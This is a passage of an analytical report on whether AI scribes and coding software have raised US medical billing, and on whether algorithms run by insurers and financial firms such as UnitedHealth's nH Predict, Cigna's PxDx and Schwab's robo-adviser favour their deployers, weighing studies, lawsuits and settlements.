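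For the software of 2006 to 2015, the evidence suggests that inpatient billing rose mainly because coding became more complete, though templates and copied text also produced some false codes. Hospitals may still have checked their coding only for errors that lowered their payments. More accurate coding should have reduced both underpayments and overpayments, but Joiner and Lin found fewer underpayments and no clear change in overpayments.

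A review that looks only for missing codes would produce the same pattern because it leaves wrong codes in place, as in the earlier kidney stone example. But Joiner and Lin's result doesn't prove that hospitals reviewed records this way. A menu of diagnoses could also produce the pattern, since it helps doctors add conditions more than it helps them remove any. Underpayments fell most at for-profit hospitals, by 49.6 percent. These hospitals may have looked harder for revenue, or they may have had more missed codes to find.

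The test by Gowrisankaran and colleagues could in principle detect one kind of one-way review. If a hospital searched harder for true complications where the reward for coding them had grown, it would use the top codes more often there, and this would count as upcoding in the test. The researchers found no such pattern, which is weak evidence against the method of the hypothetical Riverside hospital. But the test would not detect a hospital that looked for missing codes in every chart, whatever the condition, and never looked for wrong ones.

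Hospitals can also use software to find care they should not bill for. Shi found that the recovery audits, which put hospitals' revenue from unnecessary care at risk, led them to adopt technology for detecting it. Shi also found that complying with the audits cost hospitals $216 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved.

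## Are AI scribes and coding tools raising bills?

The software in those inpatient studies added a diagnosis only when a doctor picked it from a menu or left a template unedited. Tools that spread after 2022 can write the note and propose the codes. In 2026, a university, a data company, an insurers' association and a health policy institute published work on whether these tools had raised bills. Hospitals and billing companies disputed the insurers' figures.

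### From the conversation to the claim

Suppose the woman with diabetes and a sore knee also mentions that she sleeps badly. The doctor tells her to cut down on coffee and says they will look at it again in the spring. A doctor typing up notes after hours might leave that out, but an AI scribe would probably include it. The note then records three problems instead of two, which can help justify a higher visit level. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives $10 to $40 as an example of the price difference between levels.

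A coding tool may then read the note. According to GAO's July 2026 briefing, *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, tools that suggest codes for a human coder to review are already widely used, and newer ones can assign codes without a coder. In a hospital, the software has more records to search, including laboratory results and old notes. One low blood count can suggest anaemia, which may move the patient into a group for which the hospital is paid more.

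Revenue can also rise without any change in coding. A doctor who finishes notes sooner can see another patient, and a fuller note may stop an insurer from refusing a claim.

GAO found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy and called their overall effect on spending uncertain. One developer reported that its coding software was more than 95 percent accurate at a five-hospital system. At that rate, 100,000 codes could still include almost 5,000 errors, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those errors raised bills.

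### More visits and slightly larger bills at UCSF

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) had the best data of the year because the researchers knew which doctors used a scribe and when each one started. The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) began offering its doctors two commercial scribes in August 2023. The researchers compared 698 doctors who adopted one with 867 who did not, over 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. A gift from Ken and Kathy Hao paid for part of the work, according to UCSF's announcement.

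The study counted relative value units, the points that Medicare's fee schedule assigns to each service. Doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more units and saw 0.80 more patients a week than expected from the comparison group. Insurers denied the same proportion of claims as before. At 2025 Medicare rates, the extra units were worth $3,044 a year per doctor, assuming 52 working weeks.

The announcement puts these increases at 5.8 percent for units and 2.8 percent for visits. If the extra visits were typical, they accounted for about half of the extra billing, and higher billing per visit accounted for the rest. This split is rough, because the 95 percent interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week. Patients may well have wanted the extra visits. The dispute over coding concerns the increase in billing per visit, which the study estimated at 0.04 units, or about $1.30.

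A 2021 change in the rules for visit levels can't explain these results, since the data start two years later. Voluntary adoption is a bigger problem, because a doctor who was already planning to take on more patients might have signed up for a scribe for that reason. Holmgren and colleagues compared each doctor with their own earlier record, and the two groups' billing had moved in parallel before adoption, but neither fact rules this out. They acknowledge that early adopters may differ from other doctors and recommend a randomised study.

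One of their adjustments may hide part of the effect. They adjusted for how ill each patient was, using an index of conditions from the year before the visit. If scribes add diagnoses, the patients of clinicians who use them will look sicker at later visits, and the adjustment will remove some of the increase the study was meant to measure.

The steady denial rate is weak evidence that the codes were right, because a note that overstates the visit still supports the claim, as does a chart filled from a template.

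The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit funded by the Peterson Center on Healthcare, gives a larger figure in its October 2026 report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. The report is mainly a plan for changing how AI is evaluated and paid for in healthcare, according to *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026). It also describes a health system where revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, according to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). That is about four times the UCSF figure of $254, but the two are hard to compare because UCSF's researchers priced everything at Medicare rates, while a health system's revenue also depends on what private insurers pay.

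### Six health systems and a change in the rules

Trilliant Health, a data company, tracked outpatient claims from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly announced they were using AI scribes. The share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points, and at one system it rose from 60.5 to 80.0 percent. For returning patients, the increase was 7 to 12 points.

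The study had no comparison group, and most of the period it covered came before scribes were common. The rules for visit levels also changed partway through. Until 2021 a doctor generally had to document a detailed history and examination to bill a high level. Under the new rules, a doctor who spent 45 minutes with a new patient could bill level four based on time alone.

For a rough comparison, an earlier Trilliant Health analysis found that the share of returning patients' visits billed at level four in doctors' offices generally rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. That rise of 6.5 points for one level over five years isn't far below the 7 to 12 points for two levels over six years at the systems with scribes, so much of the rise at those systems might have happened without scribes.

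High-level billing for returning patients rose in every group of diagnoses from 2021 to 2024. These figures exclude the initial effect of the new rules, although doctors may have taken years to adapt to them. The rise was largest, from 46.6 to 62.9 percent, in a category that includes check-ups and screening, where sicker patients are unlikely to explain it. For ear diseases, the rise was only from 33.1 to 35.0 percent.

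Trilliant Health thinks fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But one vendor's settings could raise billing codes at several of these systems without a conspiracy, since the systems share a fee schedule and can buy from the same vendors. The company also argues that insurers could find out whether fraud is occurring by checking claims against the scribes' digital records of each visit. That would be a good test where recordings exist, but GAO warns that some tools may not keep recordings or transcripts.

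### The insurers' two estimates

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's March 2026 analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), covered privately insured hospital admissions from April 2022 to March 2025. Among admissions where a complication could raise the payment, it measured how many had one on the bill. The association represents insurers that cover about one in three Americans and pay many of the bills in question. According to BenefitsPRO (2026), the analysis came from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that the association part-owns.

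That share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent at the 10 percent of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the others. Inpatient costs per member grew by about 9 percent between 2023 and 2024, and the researchers attribute roughly a fifth of that growth to coding.

That estimate comes from recalculating the 2024–2025 bill as if the proportion of complicated cases had stayed at its 2022–2023 level, and treating the difference as the cost of coding intensity. Any real increase in how sick patients were would therefore be counted as coding intensity. The gap between the two groups of hospitals is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the fastest-growing tenth will always grow faster than the rest, with or without AI.

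Wennberg and colleagues had no direct data on which hospitals used which tools. They cite a 2024 survey in which nearly a third of US hospitals reported using generative AI, and list press releases from vendors and their customers. They don't show that the fastest-growing hospitals were the ones using the tools.

The timing doesn't fit an AI explanation well either. The researchers treat 2022–2023 as the period before significant AI adoption. But at the fastest-growing hospitals, the share of complicated cases had risen by 7.4 points by the end of 2023, or 1.2 points a quarter. It rose by another 5.6 points over the next five quarters, or 1.1 points a quarter. If AI had caused the increase, the rise should have sped up as the tools spread, unless these hospitals adopted them unusually early. A longer-running effort to code more cases as complicated would fit the figures at least as well,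 and federal inspectors found a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019.

Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* gives a much larger national estimate, putting the possible cost of AI-enabled coding at $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The research brief covers only inpatient claims, so it doesn't support the outpatient figure, which is more than two-thirds of the total.

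In September the association published a second estimate, this time for its own member companies. They spent an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the main reason for the stay, accounted for $653 million of that. Among patients having major bowel surgery, codes for partial blockage of the intestine rose 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. The companies cover more than 100 million people, so the extra cost was less than $5 a year per person covered.

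Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), a blog post drawing on a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association release and CNBC's interviews, reports that more than 60 percent of hospital systems began using AI coding tools as complex coding grew. The timing alone doesn't show that the tools caused the growth. Luke Chalker, who oversees data science at the association, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools were "playing a role".

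The table compares how well each study could separate the effect of AI from other causes.

| Study | Evidence on who used a tool | Comparison | Exposed to the 2021 visit rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and colleagues | Each doctor's adoption date | Doctors at UCSF without a scribe | No, the data start in 2023 |
| Trilliant Health | Public announcements by six systems | None | Yes |
| Wennberg and colleagues | National surveys and press releases | Hospitals where coding grew more slowly | No, the rules covered office visits |
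| Association's September estimate | Share of hospital systems using AI coding | Spending in 2023 | No, it covers hospital stays |

### More anaemia codes, few extra transfusions

The association's best argument, which doesn't depend on knowing who used AI, is that doctors should have treated patients more if they were really sicker. Wennberg and colleagues tested this with anaemia from blood loss around childbirth, because blood transfusion is a common treatment and shows up clearly in claims.

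| Maternity admissions, spring 2022 to early 2025 | With an anaemia code | With a transfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where anaemia coding grew by more than 30 percent | 4.0% → 12.3% | 0.8% → 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% → 8.2% | 1.1% → 1.1% |

The researchers describe transfusions at the first group of hospitals as relatively flat, although they rose by half. The mismatch is still large, since these hospitals added 830 anaemia codes and 40 transfusions for every 10,000 admissions.

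Either false codes or accurate codes for mild anaemia could produce this gap. Doctors usually reserve transfusions for severe cases and give iron for milder ones, and the study didn't count iron. The reporting rules also don't require a transfusion for anaemia to be coded. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* quotes a definition of secondary diagnoses that includes conditions present at admission and conditions that "develop subsequently", as well as those that affect treatment. Growing reluctance among doctors to transfuse probably doesn't explain the gap, because transfusions didn't fall at the other hospitals.

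In 2022 the fast-growing hospitals recorded anaemia about half as often as the others, which suggests that they had been missing cases. Catching up with the others would explain a rise from 4 to about 8 percent, but not the further rise to 12.3 percent, unless the other hospitals were also missing many cases or had healthier patients.

One Blue Cross plan checked patients' charts at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. Between 2022 and 2024, that system's anaemia coding in maternity admissions had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent. The plan reported that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of false codes in the 2026 studies. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7 percent of maternity admissions had anaemia that met the criteria:

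20% × 23.5% = 4.7%

The true rate could therefore have been higher than the 2.9 percent the system coded in 2022. It may have missed some real cases before and then added many false ones.

The insurer used its own obstetrician for this audit, and the brief omits the criteria and the number of charts. The insurer also chose this hospital system because its figures were extreme, so the result can't be applied to other hospitals. The brief doesn't specify whether the hospital system used AI.

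Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, described a third possibility to CNBC. He said that many of the diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had failed to record, but that some "clinically just don't really matter". The hypothetical Riverside hospital would produce many such codes, because it looked for real conditions only where they paid. Laboratory results could help separate true codes from false ones by showing how many of the newly coded patients had a blood count low enough for the diagnosis, but they wouldn't show why the hospital had looked for it.

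Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, accepts that correct coding may explain some of the increase, but she told reporters she thinks "technology-enabled upcoding" is more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

### Undercoding, sicker patients and the insurers' own interest

Hospitals argue that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August, attributes this to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler care out of hospitals, which leaves them with more complex cases. It also points to changes in coding rules. As evidence, it cites a 5 percent rise in the hospital case-mix index between 2019 and 2024.

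That index is a poor measure for this purpose. It is the average payment weight of a hospital's patients, and the weights depend on the hospital's own codes, so more intensive coding raises the index even if patients are no sicker. The shift of simpler care to outpatient clinics is a more plausible explanation for surgery than for childbirth, since most births still take place in hospital. An ageing population is also unlikely to explain why anaemia codes in new mothers tripled in three years.

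LaPointe reports that billing companies blame the billing system instead of AI and say their tools record conditions that hospitals used to miss. Trilliant Health adds that some doctors may have billed too low because they feared the False Claims Act, the law against billing the government falsely. This is plausible, and the evidence on older electronic records also pointed to fewer missed codes. But if the tools were only correcting past omissions, the increase should level off once they had found the missed conditions. The 2026 studies don't report how many unsupported codes the tools removed.

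Doctors also want scribes for reasons unrelated to billing. Trilliant Health cites a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems in which burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days of using one. But vendors increasingly market scribes as a way to raise revenue too. *Policy brief*, a December 2025 article on scribes and what it calls the coding arms race, notes that Doximity now offers a basic scribe for free, so other vendors have to compete on what their software does after transcription, including support for more complex codes.

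Insurers have an interest in the finding too, because they save money when they can reject or reduce a code. In a PwC survey, nearly 70 percent of health plans named providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the three main trends that would raise commercial costs the following year (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). Medicare's administrator, Mehmet Oz, has also predicted that AI will "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). The survey reports the opinions of the companies paying the bills, and Oz was making a forecast, so neither is a measurement of AI's effect on billing. Independent researchers could test the association's conclusion if they had its hospital-level claims and a list of which hospitals used which tools.

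### Automatic downcoding

Some insurers already act on their suspicions. The American Hospital Association describes programmes that automatically pay for a lower level of care than the hospital or doctor billed, without anyone reading the medical record. Providers can appeal. The association, whose members lose money from the practice, says that plans often reverse their decisions, but it gives no figures for appeals or reversals.

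Suppose a clinic bills 100 visits at level four, and 90 of them are correct. An insurer's software cuts 20 of the 100 to level three. If it picks no better than chance, it will cut 18 correct claims and two wrong ones. If each cut is worth $40, the clinic loses $720 it had earned, and the insurer recovers $80 it had overpaid. Software that targets doctors with unusual billing would probably do better than chance, but some of those doctors treat unusually sick patients.

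An appeal over $40 may not be worth the staff time, so the clinic has a reason to buy software that writes stronger notes, or that bills higher to make up for the cuts. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial at Blue Cross companies. That assurance may not cover downcoding, where the insurer pays the claim at a lower rate instead of refusing it. The UCSF study may also have missed downcoding, because it measured what doctors billed and whether insurers denied it, and a reduced payment might not have counted as a denial.

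PHTI's October report argues that AI tools have spread fastest where they fit fee-for-service payment, which rewards volume and administrative complexity. PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, said in *AI's rocky road in health care* (Owens, 2026) that without changes to payment, "everything gets more expensive and we don't get the benefits we hope for". PHTI's earlier report, *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), attributes $266 billion of annual waste in US healthcare to administrative complexity, and $59 billion to $84 billion to fraud and abuse. If hospitals and insurers use software against each other, the extra administration could therefore cost more than the false codes that insurers want to remove.

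### False codes and revenue settings

The UCSF study is good evidence that billing rose after doctors adopted a scribe in at least one health system. It is unknown how much of the increase was false billing. Holmgren and colleagues call for further research to distinguish upcoding from extra services and accurate coding. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need the recording of the visit as well as the note.

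None of the 2026 studies examined how a tool chose its suggestions, so they can't show whether anyone tuned one for revenue. In examples collected by Wennberg and colleagues, Ambience advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician, and Arintra reports a 5.1 percent rise in revenue at Mercyhealth. These gains don't show tuning for revenue either, because a vendor that only wanted complete notes could report the same ones.

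## Do tools run by insurers and financial firms favour their deployers?

A scribe that overstates a visit might be too thorough, and a tool that suggests an extra scan might be too cautious. Insurers' tools offer a clearer test of financial influence, because Medicare's fixed payments reward a Medicare Advantage insurer both for recording more illness and for providing less treatment. An overcautious tool would find more illness and recommend more care, so if one insurer's tools find more illness but recommend less care, the insurer's financial incentives are a better explanation than caution.

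In an example from MedPAC, Medicare in 2022 paid a plan $8,010 a year for a typical 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and another $3,620 if the plan also recorded vascular disease. If the same man broke a hip and went to a nursing facility that charged the plan $500 a day, sending him home a week early would save the plan $3,500, about as much as it would gain from the extra diagnosis.

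Insurers have an innocent explanation for tools that add diagnoses and for tools that shorten stays. Medicare wants complete diagnoses, and Congress invited private plans into the programme partly so that they would cut unnecessary care. Advice that favours the insurer is therefore only a first clue to bias. It also matters whether the tools correct mistakes that benefit the insurer, by deleting wrong diagnoses and extending stays that are too short.

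### Finding more diagnoses

Most diagnoses reach Medicare through claims from doctors and hospitals, but insurers also look for diagnoses missing from those claims. In a chart review, the insurer's staff or contractors search a member's medical records for them. Software can flag likely cases, such as a member who takes insulin and so probably has diabetes. Some insurers send doctors a form listing suspected conditions and pay them for completing it or for each diagnosis they submit. Others send a nurse to the member's home for a health assessment.

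According to MedPAC, some plans and vendors appear to use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in revenue. This can make a review one-sided even if the reviewer deletes every unsupported code they find, because they will find few to delete if the software sends only charts that are probably missing a code.

In 2022, chart reviews identified 9.0 million conditions that raise insurers' payments but appeared on no other record of a doctor's visit or hospital stay that year. Those conditions brought insurers about $24 billion in 2023. Conditions recorded only in health assessments brought in $15 billion. Allowing for overlap, MedPAC puts the total at $34 billion, or about half of all the extra coding in Medicare Advantage. The patients may well have had these conditions, but nobody billed for treating them that year.

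MedPAC's latest estimate of the overpayment from coding is $22 billion for 2026. It starts from risk scores 10 percent above those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Medicare already cuts every plan's scores by 5.9 percent to offset heavier coding, which leaves

1.10 × (1 − 0.059) = 1.035

or about 4 percent after rounding. The projection for 2025 was $28 billion. The fall comes mainly from a new payment model that dropped or limited the diagnoses that private plans coded most heavily. For instance, diabetes with complications now adds no more to the payment than diabetes without them.

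The industry disputes the estimate. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by leaders of the Medicare agency that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. If that range is comparable with MedPAC's 4 percent, the overpayment would be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion. MedPAC lists several recent studies by other researchers whose estimates were slightly higher than its own.

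All these figures combine false diagnoses with true ones. One working paper that MedPAC describes comes closer to separating them by following patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices, many of which share in insurers' payments. The patients' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years, but the patients used no more care, and their risk scores calculated from prescriptions did not rise. If the patients had become sicker, or if doctors had found serious illnesses they used to miss, some patients should have started new treatment.

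The incentive doesn't affect every insurer equally. Among the ten largest Medicare Advantage companies in 2024, coding intensity ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above it. They all work under the same payment rules, so the difference must come partly from the companies' own choices.

### Lawsuits over one-way review

Several whistleblowers and the Justice Department have sued insurers under the False Claims Act over one-way reviews of members' charts. In 2016, a federal appeals court accepted in James Swoben's case against UnitedHealth and others that a review designed to avoid finding wrong codes could violate the law. A judge dismissed the government's own complaint in that case in 2017, and the government did not refile it.

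| Insurer | Main allegation | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Added codes from chart reviews and kept others that the charts did not support | In March 2025 a court-appointed special master recommended a ruling for UnitedHealth |
| Anthem, now Elevance | Used chart reviews only to add codes | In 2022 a judge refused to dismiss the case |
| Cigna | One-way chart reviews, and diagnoses from home visits that no other record supported | Settled for $172 million in 2023 |
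| Kaiser Permanente | Pressed doctors to add diagnoses to the notes of past visits | Settled for $556 million in January 2026 |
| Aetna | Submitted inaccurate diagnoses | Settled for $117.7 million in March 2026 |

Of the three settlements, Kaiser's is the most relevant to clinical prompts. The government alleged that Kaiser mined patients' histories for possible diagnoses, then sent doctors queries urging them to amend their notes, sometimes more than a year after the visit. Kaiser said it settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of litigation. None of the three settlements included a court finding that the insurer broke the law.

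The UnitedHealth case, which former employee Benjamin Poehling began, shows how hard such a finding is to get. The special master concluded that the government had not produced enough evidence that the disputed codes were wrong. A one-way review is visible in a company's procedures, but proving an overpayment means showing that specific patients did not have the conditions coded for them.

UnitedHealth also faces newer, still unproven allegations. According to the American Hospital Association, Massachusetts sued the company in May 2026, accusing it of defrauding the state's Medicaid programme of $100 million. In August 2026, Hughes (2026) reported in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* that two shareholder groups allege the company shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing. If they are right, the company stopped a check that could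 have found codes to remove.

Medicare's own audits can recover money without proving fraud, but it is uncertain how much. In 2023 Medicare adopted a rule that let it apply the error rate in a sample to a whole contract. Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. The government has appealed. If an audit sampled 201 members of a contract, as earlier audits did, and found an average overpayment of $500, Medicare would recover about $100,000 from the sample alone. If the contract had 50,000 eligible members, applying the result to all of them would recover $25 million.

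### Aledade's coding software

Aledade, a Maryland company, helps independent doctors' practices run networks that can share in Medicare's savings. Some of those practices also treat Medicare Advantage members. Khushwinder Singh worked there as a senior medical director for five months in 2021 and sued the company later that year. The Hospitalist's *Largest US Independent Primary Care Network Accused of Medicare Fraud* (2024) describes the complaint, in which Singh calls the company's software "rigged".

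Singh alleges that the software and guidance reclassified anxiety as depression, which was worth up to $3,300 a year per patient. They also allegedly reclassified people over 65 who reported more than one drink a day as having a substance use problem, worth $3,680, and overweight patients as morbidly obese, worth about $2,500. Singh further alleges that some practices coded diabetes with complications for more than 90 percent of their Medicare Advantage patients with diabetes, and that staff ran an initiative called "no diagnosis left behind". He says the company fired him for objecting.

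Aledade calls the case baseless and says that its software gives doctors data and guidance, and that the doctors alone make the medical decisions. The Justice Department declined to join the case in January 2024. Aledade welcomed that decision, but the department has said in other cases that declining to join has no bearing on the merits. Singh can continue without the government. In March 2024 the case was pending and Aledade had not yet answered in court. No ruling on the allegations has come to light since.

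Checking a copy of the software from 2021 for a rule that turns anxiety into a diagnosis of depression could settle much of this dispute. Rules with some medical basis would be harder to judge. For example, doctors often advise older patients to stay near one drink a day, so a prompt to ask about alcohol would be reasonable, but a diagnosis based on the patient's answer alone would not.

Singh's complaint stayed under seal for more than two years, as whistleblower complaints do while the government investigates. By April 2026, whistleblowers had filed more than 780 suits of all kinds in that fiscal year, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Some may concern newer AI coding tools, but the public wouldn't know yet.

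### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. Lokken's estate now leads a proposed class action, which Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive turned industry critic, describes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

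The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let software called nH Predict replace its doctors' judgment. The software compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and forecasts, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. It belongs to naviHealth, which began managing this kind of care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019 and became a UnitedHealth subsidiary in 2020.

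In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegation. It says that nurses and therapists known as care coordinators can approve coverage, but only doctors can refuse it, and that the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. According to the company, coordinators use the forecast to plan for the patient's return home and to help decide when to next review whether the stay still qualifies.

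That last use could affect coverage even if the company's account is entirely true. Suppose each review has a 10 percent chance of ending a patient's coverage. A patient then has a 19 percent chance of losing coverage over two reviews and a 34 percent chance over four. If a short forecast leads to earlier and more frequent reviews, it will shorten some stays even though the forecast isn't itself a denial. Nobody has published the data that would show whether this happens.

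Managers may also have treated the forecast as a target. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported from internal documents that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. Potter adds that staff who missed the goal risked discipline. On a 17-day forecast, 1 percent is about four hours, so the goal makes sense only as an average over many patients. It would still give coordinators a reason to question long stays, much as HMA's emergency doctors had a reason to admit patients.

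The best-known figure in the case, a 90 percent error rate, is weak evidence of how often denials were wrong overall. The plaintiffs allege that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information on whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest was probably lower. But a company that knows almost nobody appeals has little financial reason to avoid mistakes.

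Majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, and accused the three of deliberately refusing costly rehabilitation care to raise profits. Their *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) reports that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The rate rose while the company was automating its reviews.

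This supports the prediction that an insurer's systems would reduce care, but it can't isolate the effect of nH Predict. The Senate figures cover requests for approval before care begins, while much of the lawsuit concerns coverage that ended partway through a stay. UnitedHealth says its doctors never relied on the tool to refuse advance requests, though its coordinators used it in some of those reviews until May 2023. naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures, which could have raised denials without any software. In July 2026 senators wrote to the three insurers again after the health department's inspector general published new reports on denials. Their letter notes that the insurers say they are reducing the burden of advance approval (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026).

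The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealthcare had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A trial would therefore be about who or what made the decisions, not whether Lokken needed more care.

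In March 2026, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on the goals of its nH Predict tool, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid care coordinators (*Order*, 2026). The company does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may learn what UnitedHealth wanted from the tool but not how it calculates the length of a stay.

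In August 2026, UnitedHealth and the plaintiffs were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence against the claim that members overpaid for their insurance. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) requires the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify the class by December 31, 2026, and under its timetable the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

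### Refusals in bulk, and vendors paid from savings

It is also unclear whether a doctor's approval means anything in Cigna's PxDx system, which compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. When they don't match, a doctor can refuse the claim without opening the patient's file. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

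Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology that speeds up payment to doctors for common, low-cost tests. It also said that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. This fairly answers part of the criticism, but a patient can still receive the bill. Members sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a judge let part of the case continue.

In one document from that reporting, Cigna estimated that adding one nervous-system test to PxDx would lead it to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it used to pay, saving roughly $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Any insurer would estimate the cost of a policy change, so the document doesn't prove that the saving was the reason for this one. An auditor would want to know whether Cigna ever added a rule it expected to lose money on.

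Medicare has given some vendors a similar stake. Its WISeR pilot began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers traditional Medicare, where advance approval used to be rare. Private companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes and some arthroscopic surgery for arthritic knees. They receive a share of the spending their reviews avert. If the share were 10 percent, a company would earn $500 for stopping a $5,000 operation and nothing for approving it.

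In clinical trials, this kind of surgery did little for arthritic knees, so a refusal could spare the woman with the sore knee a useless operation. But the vendor would earn the same $500 for stopping an operation she needed, unless she or her doctor successfully contested the refusal. The Medicare agency tries to limit this risk by requiring a licensed clinician to make each refusal and by tying part of the vendor's payment to quality measures. UnitedHealth and Cigna also say their doctors make the refusals, so the value of requiring a clinician depends on how much time and freedom the clinician has.

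### Schwab's free adviser and its cash

Financial firms offer clearer evidence, because anyone can calculate what an investment would have earned. In March 2015 the brokerage Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that asked clients about their goals and then chose and managed a mix of funds for them. The software advised clients directly rather than through a professional. Schwab advertised that it charged no advisory fee.

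Every portfolio also held cash, from about 6 percent to nearly 30 percent. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, which lent it out at a higher rate than it paid the clients. Suppose a client invested $100,000 and the software put $10,000 of it in cash. If the bank paid 0.1 percent and lent at 2 percent, it would keep $190 a year. A client who could have earned 2 percent on short-term bonds would be $190 worse off, equivalent to a fee of 0.19 percent on the whole $100,000.

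In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Schwab had wrongly told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount had really depended on how much money the company wanted to make. Schwab's own analyses had shown that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk, but the company did not tell them this from March 2015 to November 2018.

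Three Schwab subsidiaries settled for $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. Of that, $135 million was a penalty, and the rest was profit and interest that Schwab had to give up. The company said it was proud of a product that let clients avoid an advisory fee, that cash belongs in a sound investment strategy, and that it had never hidden that it earned money for its services.

That defence has some merit, because clients could see the cash in their accounts and rivals had criticised it as soon as the service launched. But some cash is sensible for many investors, so a client who saw 10 percent in cash couldn't tell whether Schwab had chosen that figure for safety or for income. The case depended on how Schwab arrived at the amount, which only its internal analyses could show.

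### Allstate's tuning of Colossus

Colossus, which Computer Sciences Corporation sold to many American insurers, estimates what an injury claim is worth. After a car crash, an adjuster enters the claimant's injuries, treatment and prognosis. The software scores the injuries' severity and converts the score into a recommended settlement range. The adjuster then negotiates with the claimant, who is often someone the insurer's customer injured rather than a customer.

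How the software converts severity to dollars depends on the insurer. Each company "tunes" the software with a sample of its past settlements, so its choice of sample affects every later offer. Suppose ten people had similar neck injuries. Eight settled for $10,000 each, and two went to court and received $30,000 each. The average is $14,000. If the insurer leaves out the court cases as atypical, the average falls to $10,000, a cut of 29 percent. An adjuster who describes the next neck injury perfectly will still see the lower figure and have no reason to suspect that it is low.

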